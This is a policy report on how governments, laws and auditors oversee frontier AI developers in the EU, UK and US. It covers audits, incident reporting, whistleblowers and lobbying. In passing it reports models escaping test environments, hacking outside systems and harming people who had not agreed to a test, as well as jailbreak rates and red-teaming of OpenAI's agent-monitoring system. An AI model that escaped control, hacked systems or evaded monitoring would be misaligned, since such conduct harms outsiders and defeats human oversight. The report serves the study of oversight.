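If the lawyers are right, the AI Office gains its strongest powers only after a company has finished the most dangerous part of its work. A developer could train and test a model for months, or use it internally, with little scrutiny from the EU. Legislators could close this gap by extending the duties to the internal use of models above a certain level of capability.

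In October the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

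### Has the Commission stopped a model?

By early December 2026 the Commission's known enforcement of the AI Act against model providers consisted of requests for information. It had not announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model, a compulsory evaluation, or a fine for a model provider. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded companies that it could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

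Four months is too short to call the Office timid, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. The threat of a recall may also be working already, as the threat of suspension worked against TikTok's reward scheme. But OpenAI or Anthropic would lose far more by withdrawing a leading model than TikTok did by withdrawing that scheme. Several campaign groups and researchers have written to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to remove models from the market and impose fines. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to verify what companies declare, such as how much computing power they use.

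The European Commission will not have full enforcement powers over AI models released before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Few people may still be using those models by then.

The AI Office also does little to hold governments to account, because its main powers apply to companies that provide models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including those that ministries and police forces use, and the European Data Protection Supervisor checks the EU's own institutions. By March 2026, according to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission a national contact point for this work, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, until December 2027.

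### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has more technical staff than the AI Office but none of its legal powers. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the department for science and technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. At that time it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. No statute protects the institute, so a minister could cut its budget or merge it with another office without new legislation.

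Developers deal with the institute voluntarily (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). They have reason to cooperate because the institute tests their models for free, and its staff can consult government weapons and cyberattack specialists whom a company could not hire. A developer can also tell customers that a government body has examined its model.

In 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had used this access to find more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. That December the institute published results from two years of tests. It had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Outsiders could not have measured this progress from the companies' announcements.

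Voluntary access also gave the British government people who know how to test frontier models. Any future regulator would need such people, and a law alone cannot provide them. A country that starts with voluntary testing therefore gains expertise, even if it later decides that voluntary testing is too weak.

A developer can refuse to cooperate with an AI safety institute at every stage. It can decline to share a model before release, or share it so late that the institute has only days to test it. It can provide only a version with safeguards, when testers also need one without them to find out what the model can do. It can restrict what the institute publishes, and it can read the results and release the model unchanged. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Press reports the following spring suggested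 that most had not yet done so.

The institute's results may also make the industry as a whole look better than it is. Careful companies are more likely to invite testers, and all companies are more likely to do so when they expect good results. Unlike the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired, the institute's staff don't depend on the companies for their pay, but the institute could still lose access to a company's next model if it publishes a harsh report. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download.

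The institute has also caused a safety incident. In July 2026, a model it was testing with internet access took harmful actions against people who had not agreed to take part in the test. The institute later investigated and published an account saying that no harm had resulted. This was more open than many regulators are after a mistake, but the institute was investigating its own conduct, and Britain had no AI regulator that could have examined the plan beforehand or ordered the test to stop. Medical researchers need an ethics committee's approval before they experiment on people. A similar committee could review any AI test that might affect outsiders and require the testers to tell those affected at once.

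### A British parliamentary committee asks for a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each house of the British Parliament. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after a year-long inquiry, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that many existing regulators deal with some of these harms, but none coordinates the work, so some people have nowhere to complain.

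Computer Weekly also reports that the existing communications, data-protection and equality regulators have no power to refuse a new AI product or require prior approval. The committee criticised developers for passing liability to the organisations that use their models, which often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them.

The committee wants Parliament to create a single, independent body by statute. According to Woollacott, this body would:

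- receive concerns about the use of AI
- oversee AI companies and monitor harms
- set codes of practice
- require companies to be transparent
- impose sanctions

The committee also wants Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses, and its report discusses prior approval for high-risk activities. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared the proposed body to a medicines regulator. A drug manufacturer has to prove that a drug is safe before selling it, so the manufacturer bears the cost of delay, as Boeing did while the 737 MAX was grounded. The comparison is limited because a drug has a stated use and goes through standard trials, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything and testers still disagree about how to measure its risks. Prior approval would be easier to apply to a particular use, such as profiling prisoners.

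The proposal would give Britain a regulator that could impose sanctions and that a minister could not close alone. But the regulator would need people able to test models, most of whom now work at the AI Security Institute or for developers. If Parliament left the institute in its department, the regulator would depend on a minister's staff for its evidence. If Parliament moved the institute into the regulator, companies might become less open with testers who could punish them, so the regulator would need a legal right of access from the start.

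The government has not committed to either the bill or the regulator. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a response has passed. As long as Prime Minister Burnham prioritises the Manchester Compact, the voluntary system stays in place and the committee can only make recommendations.

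### The American testing centre

The main civilian AI testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and focused its mission more on national security and American competitiveness. He didn't need a vote in Congress because no statute had fixed the mission, and a later secretary could change it again the same way.

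Like the UK institute, CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's computer and on websites. They could combine these flaws with another attack to take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Cooperation works well here because the company and the testers both want to keep hackers out, but it is less likely to work when the remedy is to delay a product by six months.

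CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards to get DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is a useful warning to customers. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American exports, so foreign buyers may want a second opinion from a testing body with no stake in the sale.

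CAISI can publish its results or give them to the developer or other agencies, but it cannot fine anyone or stop a release. When Lutnick made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, he published no CAISI test results to support the order. No rule requires his department to consult CAISI before halting a model or to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI also has no authority over the defence and intelligence agencies' own tests.

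### Where incident reports go in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If people are in immediate danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

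The law defines these incidents narrowly. A model escaping its developer's control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test the developer designed to provoke it. A company could therefore argue that California did not require it to report a hack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

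SB 53 seems to go further than the EU's AI Act in one respect. It requires the largest developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release. But the companies write them, and the office has no power to inspect the models or demand the underlying tests.

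The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, which makes companies more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking what the office does with them. The office must publish a yearly summary, without company names, from 2027. It cannot order a developer to do anything, even if it concludes from a report that a model is dangerous.

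California's attorney general can sue an AI developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own published plan. A company that stood to gain $1 billion from a violation would still profit after hundreds of such fines. The penalty is better suited to enforcing the duty to report, since filing a form costs little. But a company might still risk a fine rather than reveal an incident that would frighten its customers or investors.

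New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. The law creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which has long experience of examining companies that are reluctant to share their files. The new office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

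New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, so neither state's office can issue a stop order. A report can still have consequences if an official passes it to someone with more power. A federal agency might open an investigation, or legislators might use several similar incidents to argue for a stricter law. Neither state's law requires anyone to take any of these steps.

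### Powers compared

The table compares these bodies by the six powers and protections that an oversight body may have, and by their reach over military use.

| | European AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | Regulator the UK committee wants | CAISI | California's emergency office | New York's AI office (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | documents, models and source code, by law | by agreement | transparency rules | by agreement | companies' reports and summaries | companies' reports |
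| Stop order | yes, through the Commission, not yet used | no | prior approval under discussion | no | no | no |
| Penalties | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | none | sanctions | none | up to $1 million, through the attorney general | up to $3 million, through the attorney general |
| Protection from removal and budget cuts | none separate from the Commission | none in statute | independence in statute | none in statute | none from the governor | none from the governor |
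| Technical staff | about 40 in the safety unit | more than 100 | would have to recruit | specialists in a standards agency | an emergency agency, not a testing body | a new unit in a financial regulator |
| Publication | yes, but must protect business secrets | yes, within its agreements | not settled | yes, within its agreements | yearly summary without names | yearly report |
| Military use | no power over purely military systems | advice only | not settled | no authority over the armed forces | no authority over the armed forces | no authority over the armed forces |

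The AI Office has the strongest powers, but the UK institute has the larger team of testers, so the two could help each other. If the institute found a dangerous ability in a model on sale in Europe, it could tell the AI Office, which could demand the developer's files and, if necessary, restrict the model. The institute's agreements with developers would have to allow this, and developers that expected the institute to pass on its findings might share less with it.

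No public AI body now operating can compel an army to show how it uses AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so a developer that knew of a danger arising only from lawful federal military use would not have to include it in the summaries it sends to the state.

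## Outside auditors and evaluators admitted by AI companies

The public AI bodies in the United States cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so private auditors and evaluators, usually chosen by the developer, do much of the outside checking there. Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire an auditor, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one, and some companies have invited evaluators without any such obligation.

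### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases at Anthropic alone.

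Each company committed itself to four "layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
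- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

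| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal safety team | its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | how long the timetable may run |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for the controls | who decides whether they are high enough |
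| 31 January 2027 | hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | whether it takes place, since the companies only "aim" to hold it |

A company can meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The company picks the auditor and presumably pays it, since the accord provides no other source of money. Their contract specifies which models, records and staff the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee, and neither has to publish anything. An auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can tell the committee but cannot delay the release.

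A board committee can have the power to delay a release if the company grants it. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its safety committee could do so until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they obtained a promise that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of 20 concessions.

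The accord requires no such promise from the other five companies. It also does not protect the committee's members from the people they oversee. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

No one enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and a company that breaks it faces no set penalty. The Federal Trade Commission might have a deception case if a company falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, but the president now controls the commission. The administration could also pressure a company through contracts or export rules, as it did with Anthropic. But it can use those same means against a company that keeps its promises and ignore one that breaks them.

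### Is a voluntary accord enough?

Vice President JD Vance welcomed the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that White House adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

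The best argument for this approach is speed. If the companies keep to the December dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. Illinois passed its law before the accord but will not require an audit until 2028. Because nobody yet knows exactly what a good audit of a frontier company should include, it also helps that companies can revise a voluntary standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The six have agreed to meet regularly for this purpose.

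The accord may also make a later law easier to pass. Its signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", and they would struggle to argue that steps they had already taken were impossible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But a government that considers the matter settled has little reason to go further, and companies that write the standards together may choose ones they already meet.

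Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Another might leave a serious risk out of the auditor's assignment, and customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

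Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers. An executive at another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and acknowledges that rules would help careful auditors commercially by protecting them from competitors who undercut them. The criticism is still sound, but certified auditors in the Gujarat trial misreported pollution, which suggests that accreditation alone would help audit firms more than the public. Changing who selects and pays the auditor would address the problem more directly, but neither article proposes taking that choice away from the developer.

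### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. The audits apply to the largest frontier developers, which the act defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

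The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer hire any auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in frontier safety. Illinois does not license these auditors. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

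These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still replace an auditor after a bad one, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act could have reduced this pressure by fixing the auditor's term at several years, or by letting the state assign auditors and collect the fees. Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge the large developers for the cost of running the law, which gives the state a way to collect the money.

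The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for the auditor to prove later what a document contained.

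The auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, which includes the level of risk at which it will take precautions, so a developer with a weak framework could get a good report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers responsible have enough authority. As the act is worded, the audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

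Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted copy. A developer could use redactions to hide an embarrassing finding, and the attorney general might have to go to court to see the full text.

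Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty, including for failing to hire an auditor or publish the audit report, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. A critical audit report does not stop a release, and audits are not tied to releases, so a developer could launch several models between audits. For each new model, the developer must publish a report that mentions the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they may not have been involved at all.

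Using the accord's auditors is unlikely to satisfy Illinois's act. The act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state finds the federal requirements for audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as its own. The accord is voluntary and does not cover incident reports. If Congress made it law, Illinois could still reject it as too weak, unless Congress also overrode the state's law. The White House has proposed such an override in a framework that would create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

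### Connecticut's approved verifiers

A Connecticut law from May 2026 sets up a pilot programme in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A research institute will evaluate the programme and recommend what to do next, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The programme starts on 1 July 2027, according to the audit company BABL AI.

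Verifiers that need the department's approval must satisfy it as well as their clients, which gives the state some control over quality that Illinois lacks. But if companies can choose among the five, they may still prefer the most lenient, so the department would need to recheck some of the work to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

| | White House accord | Illinois | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
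| Who may audit | anyone the company considers an independent auditor | anyone with "demonstrated competence" | up to five organisations that the state approves |
| What they check | the company's safety controls | the company's own framework and internal controls | compliance with state AI and privacy laws |
| Start | auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | audits from January 2028 | July 2027 |
| Penalty for having no audit | none | up to $1 million, then $3 million | none for companies outside the pilot |

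The department could also use the pilot to gather evidence by assigning verifiers at random to some companies, letting others choose their own, and comparing the reports. With ordinary businesses taking part, the pilot might have enough participants for such a test.

Wilf-Townsend hopes that private auditors can be more independent of the president than a federal agency. The state programmes fit this idea better than the accord does, because a president cannot dismiss the state officials who oversee them.

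### METR's review of OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has shown how much an outsider can do when a company invites it in. In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, three weeks and deep access to test the system it uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, and METR published its findings on 22 October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

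The report was critical, and OpenAI described changes to its monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every evaluation and every training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The review's publication is evidence that a company will sometimes let outsiders criticise a system that matters to its safety.

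The three months between the date of the tested system and the report gave OpenAI time to fix faults before attackers could read about them, much as security researchers usually warn a software maker before they publish. But the public learned about the system only after it might have changed, and customers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs unless someone tested the system again.

An evaluator invited by a company may not be free to publish its findings. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that the company's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its report. Such a review can keep dangerous details out of print, but the same staff also protect the company's reputation. A fairer agreement would let the company remove only specified kinds of secrets and let the evaluator say publicly that the company had removed something.

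METR's policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has less to lose financially than a commercial auditor, but like the UK institute, it still depends on companies inviting it back. A company that never invites evaluators avoids critical headlines, so customers who compare published reports may wrongly conclude that a more open company is less safe. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove this advantage of secrecy.

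### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access by what an auditor can see and do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the model's answers to the auditor's requests | harmful behaviour that those requests happen to trigger |
| Grey-box | also some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | how close the model came to giving a different answer |
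| White-box | the weights and all internal calculations, with the ability to retrain the model | abilities that safeguards conceal in ordinary use |
| Outside-the-box | training data, code, internal test results and other records | how the company built the model and which tests it skipped |

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's internals, and access to the company's records. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send requests and read the replies, may test a model for weeks without finding the request that makes it misbehave. With white-box access, the auditor can search for such a request mathematically, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. The company's records help the auditor decide where to look.

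Developers reasonably worry that an auditor could leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tests through a special interface, or on the company's own secure computers, without being able to copy the weights.

The accord guarantees none of these kinds of access. Illinois law guarantees much of the last kind, because auditors can see the records they need to check compliance. It does not mention weights, and a developer could argue that auditors don't need them to check whether it followed its own framework. METR's researchers had deep access to a monitoring system, which is separate from the model it monitors. By contrast, the European Commission has the legal power to demand weights, code and records.

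An audit also needs enough time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited checks of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's three weeks belong near the bottom of this scale, despite the depth of access. Illinois requires an annual audit but sets no minimum length, and the accord does not say how often audits should take place.

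### Dismissals at OpenAI

Even an auditor with every file may need an employee to explain which ones matter. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who could speak to the employees who raised such warnings might learn about a danger long before it appeared in an incident report.

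On 9 October 2026, thirteen days before METR published its review, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

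The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written policy while doing what they thought their work required. A company also needs to keep some information secret, since details of how it monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. But no independent body has examined the evidence in public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it equally. Either way, other employees may now refer an evaluator's questions to a lawyer instead of answering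 them.

The law protects such employees only in part. California's SB 53, which was already in force, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem, but does not list outside evaluators. Federal law also gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but an evaluator is usually neither a government official nor a lawyer.

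From January 2027, Illinois will forbid developers to punish safety staff for disclosing violations of its act, or to prevent such disclosures by contract. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Levi and colleagues explain. Some disputes with a company will be covered, because the act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, a researcher who tells an auditor that a truthful report leaves out a useful test may not be reporting a violation.

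Connecticut's law protects employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, by the law firm Wiley. This protection could cover a warning about a dangerous model, but probably not a routine answer to an evaluator's question. Most useful conversations with an evaluator are routine, and the employee may not yet know whether there is a danger.

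A company could use its contract with an evaluator to resolve much of the uncertainty about what employees may say. The contract could name the employees who may speak freely, list the few subjects that are off limits and treat everything else as authorised. If the company accused an employee of saying too much, an arbitrator could read the employee's messages to the evaluator before the company dismissed anyone. Legislators could go further and protect any honest answer an employee gives to a legally required auditor.

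## Opinion polls, lobbying records and the fate of bills

Congress could require audits of frontier developers and protect employees who talk to the auditors. Since 2023 its members have proposed several bills that would create an oversight body or require safety reviews, but none had passed by early December 2026. Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, so public opposition is unlikely to be the reason.

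### What pollsters asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed in February said "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% said "too slowly". In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

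Poll questions about regulation are more useful than questions about AI in general, because people can hold a view of AI without wanting the government to act on it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a question that gave a reason for each side, in which 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

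None of these questions describes an oversight body. A spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer: 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. But Gallup did not ask who should appoint the experts, whether they should be able to stop a release or whether they should examine military systems.

Many of the same people may doubt that the government could do the job. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that in January, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Some of them might prefer a body outside the president's control, while others might expect any regulator to fail.

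Fear of AI doesn't reliably predict support for a particular law. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). That figure combines people who are terrified with people who are slightly uneasy.

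Advocacy groups also commission polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) includes an online survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error, not the effect of question wording, which a group that campaigns for AI rules has a reason to choose in its favour.

### Does AI decide votes?

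Most of these polls cover AI by itself, so respondents can call it an urgent problem without weighing it against other issues. But politicians need to know whether concern about AI would change anyone's vote.

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity. A week later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

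The Republicans then lost control of Congress, but voters had many other reasons to be unhappy, such as the cost of living, so the loss does not prove that the party misjudged the issue. Still, two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, while President Trump called warnings about it a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Politicians can ignore even a large majority of voters if those voters care more about other issues.

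### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024.

The register does not show how much of this money was spent lobbying on AI oversight. Meta also lobbies on children's safety and privacy, for example, and a company may discuss several bills in one meeting. The totals leave out much of what companies pay for research, advertising and public events.

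In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries in the EU's transparency register. Companies and their associations declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. The groups oppose the industry's influence, but the companies reported the figures themselves. The total covers the whole digital industry, so AI accounts for an unknown part of the increase. It also excludes the American government's trade threats, which may have put more pressure on the Commission than any lobbyist did.

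### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national set of light rules instead of separate state laws. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to the industry.

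AI money also supports stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. One of the group's two leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies Congress for AI legislation. By then the sums announced for lighter rules were more than nine times Anthropic's gift, although Public First also sought other donors. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford, as Stigler's theory would predict. The company could also believe what it says about the dangers of AI, and its conduct so far fits either explanation.

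Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his earlier work at Palantir, which supplies the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. A vote in such a race is therefore weak evidence of what people think of AI regulation.

The number of a political committee's candidates who win does not measure its influence, because committees often back people who would have won anyway. The more important effect may be on legislators who were not on the ballot. Those thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now know that it may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and that threat can deter them even if the first legislator targeted wins.

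### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American regulation.

| Channel | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that policymakers discuss some problems and not others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
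| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel and do not measure how well it works. The sample of seventeen is also small, and experts who worry about capture may have been more willing to take part. Still, only some of these channels appear in a lobbying register. A company that persuades legislators to think about AI mainly as a race with China may not need to lobby against a particular bill.

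Research on political money suggests that it buys access more reliably than votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a random selection of offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed earlier research on how legislators voted and found that in about three of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction.

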